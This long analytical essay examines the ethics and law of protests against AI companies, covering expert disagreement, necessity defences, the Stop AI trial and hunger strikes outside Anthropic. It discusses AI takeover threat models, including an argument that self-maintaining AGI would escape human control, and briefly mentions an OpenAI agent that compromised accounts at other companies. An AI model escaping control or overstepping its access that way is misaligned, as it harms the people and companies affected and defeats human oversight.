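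Many people are experts in the strong sense on how to train an AI model. It is much less clear that anyone knows many truths about systems nobody has built, so even the best-informed people may be experts on the chance of a takeover only in the weaker sense. That chance also depends on computer security and on how quickly companies and governments can react, and a brilliant programmer may know little more about governments than Ruth does. She should therefore divide her claim into parts and ask who would know about each.

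Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between rival experts:

- the arguments they give,
- how many other experts agree with them,
- their credentials and what others think of their expertise,
- their interests and biases,
- and their track records.

Ruth can't assess many of the technical arguments directly, but she can notice if one side answers every point while the other repeatedly has no answer. Goldman considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign that the first side has greater expertise. He puts much less weight on quick, fluent answers because people can practise those, so Ruth may learn more from a written exchange than from a televised debate.

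Track records help a little. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting AI takeovers, but many people have predicted what AI would be able to do by a certain date, and Ruth can look up how accurate they were. Someone who was right about the speed of progress deserves more attention when they say how soon powerful systems will arrive, but they may still be wrong about what those systems will do.

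It is harder to judge sources by their interests, because nearly everyone has some. Company researchers depend on the industry for their salaries, and campaigners depend on donors who share their fears. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what laypeople should do when all the experts may be biased, and suggests that we are often in this situation. If Ruth ignored everyone with an interest, she would have hardly anyone to consult. She could instead give extra weight to people who say something inconvenient for their side, such as a company that reports its own model's misbehaviour or a campaigner who passes on a reassuring test result.

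*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical of Goldman's project and doubts that laypeople can reliably reach better justified judgments this way. Even if that is right, Ruth can still meet Bryan's duty by checking as well as anyone could reasonably expect. She may find no good grounds for preferring either side, but that result is useful because it rules out both the claim that disaster is certain and the claim that there is nothing to worry about.

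### Is a credible minority enough?

Ten engineers inspect a bridge. Seven put the chance of a collapse this year at 1%, and three put it at 50%. If all ten are equally credible, the average is 15.7%. A mayor could sensibly close the bridge for further tests on that estimate, although a newspaper would be exaggerating if it announced that the bridge was going to fall.

So a credible minority may be enough to support some claims but not others. If only a minority of experts expect an AI catastrophe, Ruth can't cite them as proof that one is coming. She can cite them as evidence that it hasn't been ruled out, because ruling it out would take much wider agreement. Bryan's duty requires her to consider the majority's reasons, but she may still disagree after considering them carefully.

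The bridge average also depends on how independent the three worried engineers are. If they all relied on the same faulty gauge, it would be fairer to count them once, and the average falls to about 7%. Goldman warns against just going by the number of experts on each side. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that this is often a bad method but argues that Goldman's case against it relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not true in general. Opinions that share a source can still add support. If each engineer had tested the gauge before relying on it, for example, three opinions would be worth more than one. Ruth should therefore find out whether the researchers who share her fear, and those who don't, reached their views separately.

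A minority also needs more than a few people with impressive degrees, because in a field with thousands of researchers, somebody will defend almost anything. A better sign is that informed opponents think the minority's arguments are worth answering. Kapoor and his colleagues, for example, take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, although they reject the forecasts that others build on it.

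### Does company secrecy weaken the duty?

Bryan borrows Boyd Millar's principle that people are obliged to do only the checking that others could reasonably expect of them in the circumstances. Nobody could reasonably expect Ruth to read evidence that Anthropic showed to METR and redacted for everyone else. But she can read METR's conclusions, send the company questions and see whether it answers. Corporate secrecy makes some checks impossible, but she still has a duty to do others because she lives in a country where she can read and publish what she likes. Severe oppression might cancel that duty.

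Ruth can be excused for not knowing what a company keeps secret, but that doesn't entitle her to assume the worst. What she can infer from its silence depends on how often it publishes good and bad news. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a test gave an alarming result. If the company publishes 90% of its reassuring results but only 50% of its alarming ones, its silence raises that chance to about 36%. If it is equally likely to withhold either kind, the chance stays at 10%. Ruth would need some evidence of what the company tends to withhold before treating a redacted page as a warning.

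### What the banner says

If Ruth exaggerates on her banner, she misleads the public and also fails the workers. She owes it to them to check the claim she uses to justify taking their time. If she has checked a modest claim but her banner makes a drastic one, she has not checked the claim she is using.

She therefore has to state her uncertainty somewhere, though not on every placard. A placard that reads "Test it first" needs no percentage because it makes no forecast. In a leaflet, she has room to explain who gave an estimate, what it was an estimate of and who disagrees, and she should also show how far apart the experts are. In the bridge case, a leaflet that gave only the average of 15.7% would hide that none of the ten engineers believed that figure.

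### Two protesters in one doorway

Ruth and her friend Ben are sitting together in the doorway. Each thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year, and each is helping to make the workers lose 400 hours. Ben got the figure from a magazine article.

Ruth started with the same article. She traced the figure to Christiano and found that it referred to a takeover, not to everyone's death. She read the objections by Kapoor and his colleagues, as well as METR's review, and asked a sceptical friend who works in machine learning to check her leaflet for mistakes. The friend pointed to a sentence saying that the company's current models could kill millions of people, and Ruth took it out. She considered lowering her estimate but decided that 10% was still reasonable.

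The threshold formula gives the same result for both of them, because they have the same probability and are taking part in the same blockade. It leaves out how easily each could have learned more. Ben could have spent a few evenings looking for mistakes, but he left the workers to bear the risk that he had made one. People who can easily find out whether a protest rests on a mistake should do so before they burden others. This duty resembles the necessity condition on defensive force, which forbids hurting an attacker when locking the door would be enough.

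If AI is harmless, the workers have lost 400 hours for nothing. They can tell Ruth that she was wrong, but they can't fairly accuse her of not caring. They can fairly accuse Ben of being careless with their time even if AI is dangerous, because he would have been right only by luck.

Ben didn't need to repeat all of Ruth's work. He could have asked her what she had read and what her friend had said, and relied on her answers if he had reason to trust them. But he would have been in the doorway whatever she had found, so her checking didn't make his protest less likely to be a mistake. Her checking wouldn't have made her own protest less likely to be a mistake either if she had decided to go ahead before she opened the first report.

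Her checking will also go out of date, because AI models and the evidence about them can change a great deal in a few months. If she comes back next year relying only on what she read this year, she may be no better informed than Ben.

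## What do courts ask of a belief that disaster is near?

Suppose the police arrest Ruth and Ben, and both tell the court that they sat in the doorway to help prevent an AI catastrophe. They are pleading necessity, a defence for people who commit a crime to prevent a greater harm. The usual example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to escape a blizzard. The blizzard is undisputed and already happening, and the hiker has nowhere else to go. The danger Ruth and Ben describe is disputed and has not yet arrived, and they had other ways to respond to it.

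### Six things to prove in California

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's version of the defence matters most here. Judges explain it to juries using the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). Ruth would have to prove that:

1. she acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
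2. she had no adequate legal alternative;
3. she did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid;
4. she actually believed that her act was necessary to prevent the harm;
5. a reasonable person in her circumstances would have believed this too;
6. she had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

The protester can easily meet some of these requirements. She didn't build the AI, though an engineer who had trained models for five years before joining the protest might fail the sixth requirement for having contributed to the danger. Sitting in a doorway endangers almost nobody, though chaining the only exit from a crowded building might endanger the people inside. Few people would doubt that her belief was sincere.

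The fifth element is the closest to a standard of evidence. The fourth requires that the defendant actually believed the act was necessary, not just that the danger was real, and the fifth requires that this belief was reasonable. The man who dreamed that his postman was a murderer could satisfy the fourth but not the fifth. Ruth could use Christiano's and Hinton's warnings to show that a reasonable person might fear AI, and still fail to show that a reasonable person would have thought it necessary to block a door.

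Ruth has to prove that each element is more likely than not. She can do this without proving that AI will probably kill everyone, because a reasonable person might think it necessary to clear a building when there is only a one in ten chance of a bomb. The standard applies to each element separately, unlike the threshold p\*. If the jury thinks each of the six elements is 60% likely, and they are independent, Ruth wins, although the chance that all six are true is under 5%. If five are certain and the sixth is 40% likely, she loses.

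The fifth element may also be too easy for Ben to satisfy. He seems to satisfy it if a reasonable person would have believed what he believed, even though he checked nothing.

Ruth would have most trouble with the first two elements. The Judicial Council notes that necessity concerns harm in the immediate future. It cites a case in which an appeal court allowed a homeless man to use the defence against a ban on sleeping in a park. He needed to sleep and couldn't afford to do it anywhere legal. Ruth fears systems that nobody has built yet, and in the meantime she can write to politicians, sue, march or hold up her placard on the pavement. Even if none of this is working, a legal method can be adequate without being successful. Otherwise, anyone who lost an election could plead necessity.

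Planning a protest also makes the danger look less like an emergency. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10* (2025) records a trial judge's doubts about activists who had removed animals they believed to be suffering. The judge saw "some inherent conflict" between a danger so immediate that it excuses a crime and the decision to organise an event about it. The weekend Ruth spent checking her claims makes her protest more defensible to the workers, but it also shows that she had time to do something legal instead.

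The jury might never hear any of this, because a California judge has to explain the defence only if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept it. Federal judges in the western states apply a similar test under the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*. They read the defendant's evidence as favourably as they can, but may still keep the defence from the jury if that evidence is insufficient on any one element. So a judge can assume for the sake of argument that AI is about to kill everyone and still exclude Ruth's defence because she had a legal alternative, such as writing to her senator.

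### Why a killer may have less to prove

In one respect, California law demands more from people who block doors than from people who kill in self-defence. We might expect the reverse if the law followed the claim that civil disobedience needs less evidence than defensive force.

Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 505. Justifiable Homicide* (2025), a killer who claims justification must also have reasonably believed that someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury and that deadly force was immediately necessary. The danger need not have been real. But the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the killing was not justified, whereas Ruth must prove her defence. If a jury thinks there is a 30% chance that each defendant met the conditions for their defence, it should acquit the killer and convict Ruth.

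This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the burden of proof determines who loses when a court can't tell what happened, not how good the defendant's evidence had to be at the time. Someone who really was fighting off an attacker may have no witnesses, and most people would think it worse to imprison her for murder than to fine a protester for trespass.

California restricts killing differently, by requiring that the danger be imminent. A belief in future harm is not enough "no matter how great or how likely" the defendant thinks the harm is, and a danger in the near future doesn't count as imminent. Owen would lose even if he could prove that AI was 99% likely to kill everyone within three years. Because the rule doesn't depend on how good his evidence is, it doesn't support the idea that Ruth may act on worse evidence.

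### Breaking a law nobody objects to

Ruth has a further problem if she is tried in a federal court. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit considered the case of protesters who had entered a federal tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood and disrupted its work. Their disobedience was indirect, because they objected to American spending in El Salvador and not to the rules they broke. The court held that necessity is never a defence to indirect civil disobedience, and gave three reasons.

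One of the court's reasons was that a policy the government has lawfully adopted cannot count as a harm that citizens may break the law to prevent. This fits AI badly, because Congress never decided that OpenAI should build its models. The court also thought that a protest of this kind is unlikely to stop the harm, since it works only if it persuades somebody else to act. That fairly describes Ruth's sit-in. Finally, the court held that protesters always have a legal alternative, because Congress can change its mind. On this reasoning, Ruth's evidence makes no difference, because Congress's power to ban advanced AI would count as a legal alternative even if she could prove that Congress would never use it in time.

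*Schoon* does not bind a California court that is trying someone for trespass under state law, though a judge may find its reasoning persuasive.

Brownlee (2023), in *Expert Report*, argues that indirect disobedience can be as defensible as direct disobedience, because direct disobedience is sometimes impossible or unconscionable. She also describes Henry Morgentaler, a Canadian doctor who performed illegal abortions in the 1970s and 80s and persuaded three Montreal juries that he was providing a necessary medical procedure. Morgentaler could break the law he opposed, but Ruth can't, because no law orders her to build AI or forbids her to stop. A rule that favours direct disobedience therefore protects people from bad laws much better than from dangers the law doesn't address.

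Some American courts have been more open to the necessity defense. In 2019, climate protesters from Extinction Rebellion planted a garden on railway tracks that served an oil terminal in Portland, Oregon. When five of them stood trial for trespass the next year, the judge let the jury consider necessity. The six jurors could not agree on a verdict, but five wanted to acquit. Stopping an oil train is a more direct way of preventing harm than splashing paint in a tax office, and the defendants could rely on settled climate science. Even so, they had to persuade jurors that the danger was close enough and that legal methods were inadequate, and most of the jurors seem to have accepted both points.

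### Is an honest belief enough?

English law has a defence with a much lower standard of belief. Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, people have a lawful excuse for damaging property if they honestly believe the owner would have consented had the owner known about the damage and its circumstances. The belief doesn't have to be reasonable. Some climate protesters therefore argued that the owners of the buildings they damaged would have consented if they had understood what was happening to the climate.

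The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Attorney General's Reference No 1 of 2023*, decided in March 2024. It held that the circumstances of the damage may include the fact that it was part of a protest, but not the protester's political or philosophical beliefs. Evidence about climate change was therefore irrelevant to the defence.

An honest belief is still enough, however foolish, but the court has greatly narrowed what that belief can be about. If Ruth broke a company's window in London, she could no longer argue that the directors would have approved had they read what she had read about AI. A jury that heard this argument would have had to consider only whether she sincerely believed it, so a well-read protester and a badly deluded one could both have been acquitted. A court would understandably want to limit such a defence, but the limit is not evidence about the climate.

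Brownlee proposes a different way to give weight to sincerity. In a report for a British Columbia court that was trying two climate activists, she outlined a demands-of-conviction defence, which would be an excuse rather than a justification. The idea comes from Jeremy Horder, a former law commissioner for England and Wales, who would excuse certain conscientious objectors. Brownlee argues that the excuse suits civil disobedients even better because they act openly and accept the risks. The court accepted as evidence only earlier parts of her report, on the history and purpose of civil disobedience.

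Ruth would find this excuse easier to establish than necessity, because she wouldn't have to show that there was an emergency or that her sit-in was the only way to prevent it. On Brownlee's account of conviction, she would need to be consistent, be open to discussion and rely on credible facts. But the excuse, like a right to disobey, wouldn't help her decide whether to protest.

Brownlee offers the excuse only for nonviolent protest, so Owen couldn't use it, however deep his conviction.

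### The chained doors at OpenAI

In 2026, a San Francisco jury heard a case about a protest against AI. The defendant was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who had spent 40 years at the City College of San Francisco. She was an organiser of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent international ban on developing AI.

On Saturday, 22 February 2025, Kaufmyn and other members of the group went to OpenAI's headquarters. The offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Guido Reichstadter, another member, announced that they had "the right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. He then locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door, and the protesters sat down in front of it.

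OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. Kaufmyn and the others refused. The police cited them and cut the chain.

Choosing a Saturday probably kept the harm very small, since few people can have lost any work. It also left the blockade almost no chance of directly delaying anything OpenAI was building. Nearly all its value lay in the message, which the protesters could have delivered from the pavement. Reichstadter answered that blocking the doors had "gotten attention around the world". That may be a good reason to block them, but it doesn't fit the necessity defence well, because a lawful protest is still an alternative even if it attracts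 fewer journalists.

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. None of them denied blocking the doors. They told reporters that they wanted a trial to draw attention to their cause, and the group hoped theirs would be the first jury to consider whether AI might cause human extinction.

They also wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office climbed onto a stage where Altman was being interviewed and handed him a subpoena. The office had already tried to deliver it at the company's headquarters and through its website, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. A court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan,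 still planned to argue necessity, and Kaufmyn hoped to subpoena Altman again if the judge allowed the defence.

They understandably wanted Altman, since he had said publicly that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". His remark would have helped her show that informed people took the possibility of extinction seriously. But he was describing a worst case, not making a forecast, so the remark would not have shown how likely extinction was or that chaining a door would make it less likely.

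Kaufmyn described her belief as "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", and asked people what they would do if they believed that. The question is a good way to win sympathy, but it leads listeners to judge her act by her beliefs, while the fifth element of the defence requires that a reasonable person would have shared them. Her timetable was also a problem, because three years is a long time for a court looking for an emergency, even if it is frighteningly short for a species.

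### Did the jury consider necessity?

In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. Mishaan said Judge Michael Begert dismissed the first charge over free speech concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

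It is not clear whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, testified as an expert witness, and Kaufmyn said his testimony made the verdict surprising. But a judge might admit such testimony to help explain a defendant's intent without telling the jury that necessity could acquit her. The District Attorney's announcement doesn't mention the defence. The Israeli news site ynet comes closest to an answer, reporting in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) that the jury was not convinced that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law. That suggests the jurors did consider necessity, but ynet was relying on American and British reports and may just have meant that they found her guilty.

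Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days, but Mishaan explained that each day in jail earns two days of credit, so she would serve seven. This is why IBTimes UK reported a seven-day term while Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* described a two-week sentence. Her term began on 14 August. She also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

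One of her convictions was for trespass with intent to interfere with a business. The law firm Duane Morris describes an appeal ruling on the same kind of offence, in which the court held that defendants could argue that they had believed in good faith, but wrongly, that necessity made their conduct lawful. The court reasoned that this mistake might mean they lacked the required intent. The defendant in that case had asked a law professor and a former prosecutor for their opinions beforehand. A protester who checks the law carefully may therefore have a defence even if necessity itself fails. For this defence, consulting two lawyers might help Ruth more than consulting twenty AI researchers, although the researchers could tell her whether she had any reason to protest.

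### The Golden Gate Bridge

A few weeks later, another San Francisco jury reached a verdict in a protest case. On the morning of 15 April 2024, activists opposed to American support for Israel had stopped their cars across the southbound lanes of the Golden Gate Bridge, holding up traffic for about four hours. Prosecutors charged 26 people. Seven went on trial together, and their lawyers argued that the defendants had acted to protect life in Gaza and had no criminal intent.

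On 2 July 2026 the jury convicted all seven defendants of false imprisonment, obstructing a thoroughfare and unlawful assembly, and one of them of refusing to disperse. According to American Community Media's *‘Moral Conviction is Not Criminal Intent’* (2026), the jury could not agree on two other charges. Ten jurors voted to convict on felony conspiracy, the most serious charge, and eleven voted to acquit on trespassing to interfere with a business.

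In August the judge sentenced them to 30 days in jail, six months of probation and about $1,300 in fines. They could serve half the jail time through a work programme. Prosecutors dropped the conspiracy charge. KALW's *Pro-Palestine protestors get jail time for 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration* (2026) reports that they had faced up to five years and that their lawyers planned to appeal.

The bridge protesters had much firmer evidence of harm than Kaufmyn did. People disagreed bitterly about who was to blame for the deaths in Gaza and whether American policy should change, but it took no forecast to know that tens of thousands of people had died. Yet the protesters' sentences were about twice as long as her 14 days. This makes sense if the courts were responding to what the protesters did, since they trapped drivers on a bridge for four hours on a Monday morning, while Kaufmyn sat in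 front of a closed office. The comparison is rough because different judges passed the sentences for different offences, but her shorter sentence doesn't show that fears about AI were judged better founded than fears for people in Gaza.

### What can a verdict tell us?

A guilty verdict alone wouldn't show why Ruth was convicted. The jury may have decided that AI was harmless, which is the only one of the possible reasons that would be a finding about the danger. It may instead have decided that there was no emergency, that she could have protested legally, or that blocking a door was not a reasonable way to prevent extinction. Or the judge may have excluded her defence, so that the jury never considered these questions.

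Judges sometimes take a view on the danger itself. Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI concerned the company's conversion from a nonprofit to a business, and Musk's lawyers wanted Russell to tell the jury about AI's catastrophic risks. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to allow evidence about extinction. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* quotes her as saying that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible", which implies some doubt about the others. But she was deciding what a jury should hear in a dispute about a company's structure, and had not been asked to estimate the chance of a takeover.

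Some invented figures show how little we could learn from a conviction. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Ruth's belief was reasonable. Since the first two elements are so hard to satisfy, juries might convict 95% of blockaders with reasonable beliefs and 99% of those with unreasonable ones. An outsider who learns that a jury has convicted Ruth should then lower the estimate to about 49%.

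An acquittal would be more informative, because it would be five times as likely if her belief was reasonable, and it would raise the estimate to about 83%. But jurors may also acquit people they like. If sympathy frees another ten in every hundred defendants, both among those whose beliefs were reasonable and among those whose beliefs weren't, an acquittal raises the estimate only to about 58%. Even a jury that acquitted Ruth purely on the evidence would have found only that her fear was reasonable when she sat down, and that could be true even if AI turned out to be harmless.

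## How do the protests at AI companies measure up?

The San Francisco jury judged Wynd Kaufmyn for her actions on one Saturday in February 2025, but her group, Stop AI, had been blocking OpenAI's doors since October 2024. Protesters have since gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic, occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office and sat down in Anthropic's doorway on the day its shares began trading. Only some of these protesters broke the law, and their motives include fear that AI will kill everyone and anger about jobs or pensions.

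### Stop AI's plan

Most people who worry about AI safety have worked by advising companies, think tanks and governments, but Stop AI explicitly favours civil disobedience. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens the group's approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

Remmelt Ellen, one of Stop AI's organisers, explained the group's plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). At noon on 21 October 2024, members would sit at the gate of OpenAI's office on Florida Street. They expected the police to arrest them, and meant to return after each release until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, and they hoped that winning would leave them free to keep blocking the entrances.

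The press release that Ellen was explaining claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. Ellen thought the sit-ins would be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI and attract attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together. His claim needs less evidence because it mostly leaves the decision to other people, while the press release describes an attempt to stop the work whatever anyone else thinks.

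The protesters never quite chose between civil disobedience and defensive force. KQED reports that in February 2025, on a day when OpenAI's offices were closed, Sam Kirchner told a crowd that the protesters would "try to prevent" the company from building AGI. The earlier blockades may have been more disruptive, since it isn't clear how many people they kept from working.

Ellen's plan treated arrest as part of the protest, but Guido Reichstadter did not always obey the courts. In December 2025, while awaiting trial, he announced that he would protest at OpenAI again. He then went there, apparently in breach of a judge's order to keep away, and was still in jail the next day. He acted openly and faced the legal consequences, but ignoring such an order makes it harder for other people to limit the damage if a protester is wrong.

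### The argument for near certainty

Stop AI said in a press release that AGI had a more than 99% chance of causing human extinction, because nobody can prove by experiment or mathematics that it won't eventually want something that kills us. Ellen admitted this was a leap and tried to supply the missing steps.

He argued that an AGI able to maintain itself would no longer need people. Its code and hardware would vary, and the variants best at surviving and copying themselves would spread. Machines need conditions, such as extreme temperatures, that are often lethal to people, so they would gradually make their surroundings unliveable for us, whatever goals they had started with. Ellen thought no control system could track and correct enough of these effects. Failures would build up "at some unknown rate" until, over a long enough period, the risk passed 99%.

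If the risk is 1% a year and never falls, the total risk passes 99% after 459 years, but after ten years it is still below 10%. If people learn from each failure and the risk halves every year, starting at 1%, the total never reaches 2%. So the figure of 99% assumes that nobody ever gets much better at controlling AI. Even if that is true, a protester can't tell from the figure whether the danger is near. Ellen himself thought that talk of AGI within a year made no sense.

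The argument drew harsh criticism on LessWrong, a forum whose members take AI risk seriously. In the discussion under *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, one critic called it crankery and cited Paul Christiano, who had read some of the underlying work and thought the whole scientific community would probably say the same. The critic also objected to what looked like a claim to have a full mathematical proof that safe AI is impossible.

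Ellen replied that he had never claimed to have a mathematical proof. He said that Forrest Landry, the researcher whose argument he was presenting, had used a formal notation that wasn't mathematical, and was now working with another researcher, Anders Sandberg, on a mathematical model. Ellen and his colleagues had stopped using the word "proof" because readers misunderstood it. He also complained, with some justification, that calling somebody a crank doesn't identify a mistake.

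They then argued about whether failures build up. The critic pointed out that mistakes in semiconductor factories don't accumulate to the point of killing everyone inside, because people and machines notice errors and correct them. Ellen answered that a factory also depends on workers and suppliers, who would abandon it if it killed too many of them, whereas an AI that ran its own economy would face no such limit.

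This answers the example well, but it rules out only one safeguard. To reach 99% confidence, Ellen also has to show that all the others would fail. The critic thought that careful design, constraints and institutions that reward cooperation might counter the evolutionary pressures, and that nobody could be 99% confident that they wouldn't. Ellen later remarked that the critic had stopped responding, but people leave online arguments for many reasons.

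Ellen's way of arguing was better than his conclusion. He put the case to informed opponents and answered them at length. He also corrected his own side, pointing out that a colleague had wrongly combined two surveys to report that experts put the risk of extinction at 14–30%. One of those surveys, he added, had a self-selection problem. Bryan's duty to check requires this sort of openness. But the press release had already gone out, and four months later Kirchner was still complaining that OpenAI had no proof AGI would "stay safe forever". Nobody has such a proof for a dam either, which is a good reason to inspect dams but doesn't show that nearly all of them will burst.

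### Does AI protest lack the backing that climate protest has?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned Ellen that the 99% figure was all anyone would see. Readers would look up what experts think and find that only a fringe minority believed it, even among people who worry about AI. Climate protesters can point to extensive scientific work. Ellen broadly agreed with the criticism of the press release and said it would help with future texts.

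Someone else replied that climate science doesn't give much support to fears of extinction either, and that this hasn't stopped climate activists. That may be true, but even if a movement can succeed with an exaggerated claim, people stuck behind its blockade are entitled to ask whether the evidence supports that claim.

A critic in *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, another forum discussion, made the point more carefully, saying that experts widely agree that more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is bad, but not that AI will cause extinction. The post's author replied that a halt to AI development could be justified without believing in extinction, and cited a 2021 survey of 44 AI risk researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 32.5%. That survey is weak evidence of what experts in general believe, because people who think a danger is serious are more likely to make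 a career of studying it. But the author was right that protesters can demand caution without a consensus that disaster is coming, so the critics' point refutes the 99% claim but does not rule out a more modest protest.

The same critic had another worry, which applies even if the danger is real. Suppose a blockade would do more harm than good, for example by making engineers hostile to safety work. If twenty people independently consider organising one, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it would help, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes ahead. People call this the unilateralist's curse, because the decision falls to whoever is most mistaken. The critic recommended discussing the plan with a larger group first and listening to the objections.

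This adds to Bryan's account. People who share a protester's fears are poor judges of whether those fears are exaggerated, but they are good judges of whether a protest would help, because they don't want the warning to fail. If most of them think a blockade is a bad idea, their view should count for a lot. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Those who stay at home may be sincere about the danger but doubt that blocking a door would do any good.

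### The alarm over Sam Kirchner

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quotes an internal message saying that someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". KQED reports that the authorities believed the threats came from Kirchner. He had also missed a court hearing on the protest charges that day, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

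The next day Stop AI announced that Kirchner had assaulted a fellow member, and that what he had said made the group fear he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group had warned the companies' security staff. In a statement that Techdirt reproduces, it also said it knew of no specific threat and had found his home unlocked and empty. Kirchner posted that he no longer belonged to the group. According to Gazetteer SF, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since when Kaufmyn went to court for her trial in 2026, and she used a livestream to beg him to get in touch.

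These are allegations and fears rather than court findings, and none of the accounts describes an attack on anyone at OpenAI. Stop AI deserves some credit for its response. Ellen had written in 2024 that the group would refuse to work with anyone who wasn't peaceful, and it kept to this even though that meant publicly accusing a co-founder and helping to protect a company it wanted to close.

One man's alleged conduct has no bearing on whether Kaufmyn was right to sit in front of a door, but it may have made later blockades harder on the people inside. An employee who has been through a lockdown can't easily tell whether the next crowd at the entrance is peaceful, so a protest could frighten her far more than the protesters intend.

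### Two hunger strikes

A hunger strike need not break any law, and if it doesn't, it isn't civil disobedience, though it can still put pressure on people.

Reichstadter began fasting outside Anthropic's headquarters in September 2025. He wanted Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to its development. Amodei didn't respond, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because his "body was beginning to shut down", he told Gazetteer SF. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, started a similar fast outside Google DeepMind in London. He fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors, while another protester, Denys Sheremet, carried on for a time, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025).

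On the ninth day of his hunger strike, Reichstadter told Wilkins that AI companies were "consciously endangering" everyone's lives (*Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*). Some of the companies' leaders have said they are taking a risk, so he had good evidence if he meant only that they know this. If he meant that they know the risk is unacceptable, he was assuming something they deny.

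A critic in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* thought Reichstadter's fast was pointless. The critic argued that hunger strikers want to attract attention or coerce somebody, and that this one could do neither, because Anthropic wouldn't give in and only people who were already sympathetic would notice. If the critic was right, Reichstadter was risking his health for nothing, and better evidence about AI wouldn't have changed that.

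Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. Several technology news sites covered it within a week, so this one at least got noticed outside AI safety circles. Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that a second protester joined on the second day, and that several people sat with Callender around a table of empty plates at Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment.

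TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender would stop if any one of eight conditions were met. Anthropic could halt all its AI development and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Or it could put a warning on its products headed "AI might kill everyone". A halt ordered by California or the federal government would also be enough.

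Anthropic could end the fast by meeting any one of the conditions, and the easiest is presumably the warning. Disputed evidence can support the warning's claim about what "might" happen. Anthropic had already told investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks, so it would struggle to justify not telling customers the same. It could fairly object to the part of the warning about an OpenAI agent that compromised accounts at other companies, since few firms would agree to describe a competitor's accident on their own products. Halting all development would be a much bigger step and need much stronger evidence.

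Callender was also applying pressure. In *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, Ferreira (2026) reports him saying that it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if he had to fast for more than 40 days. Whether this is moral blackmail, in the sense that Lai takes from Keller, depends on what the company owes its customers. If it ought to print the warning anyway, Callender is giving it one more reason to do so. If it has no such duty, he is leaving the company to deal with his own welfare, much as the man who left his dog on a doorstep left someone else to deal with the dog.

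Another of his conditions for stopping was a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions. Protesters rarely say in advance what intellectual discovery would make them stop, and his doing so suggests that he was open to learning something. But the condition doesn't quite test whether he was wrong, because a new framework might show that AI is more dangerous than he thought. He also set limits on how far he would let his health decline, which makes it less likely that he will die for a mistake. Pho reports that he had reached his tenth day by 2 December.

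Anthropic has a decent reason not to bargain with hunger strikers, because if Amodei met everyone who stopped eating, more people would stop eating. But this doesn't justify ignoring their arguments, which the company could answer in public without meeting anyone.

### Protests about something else

On 10 August 2026, more than thirty students occupied the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington. After two hours, the police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, organised the protest with QuitGPT, an anti-AI group. One of the student organisers spoke about jobs, clean drinking water and the technology industry's money in elections.

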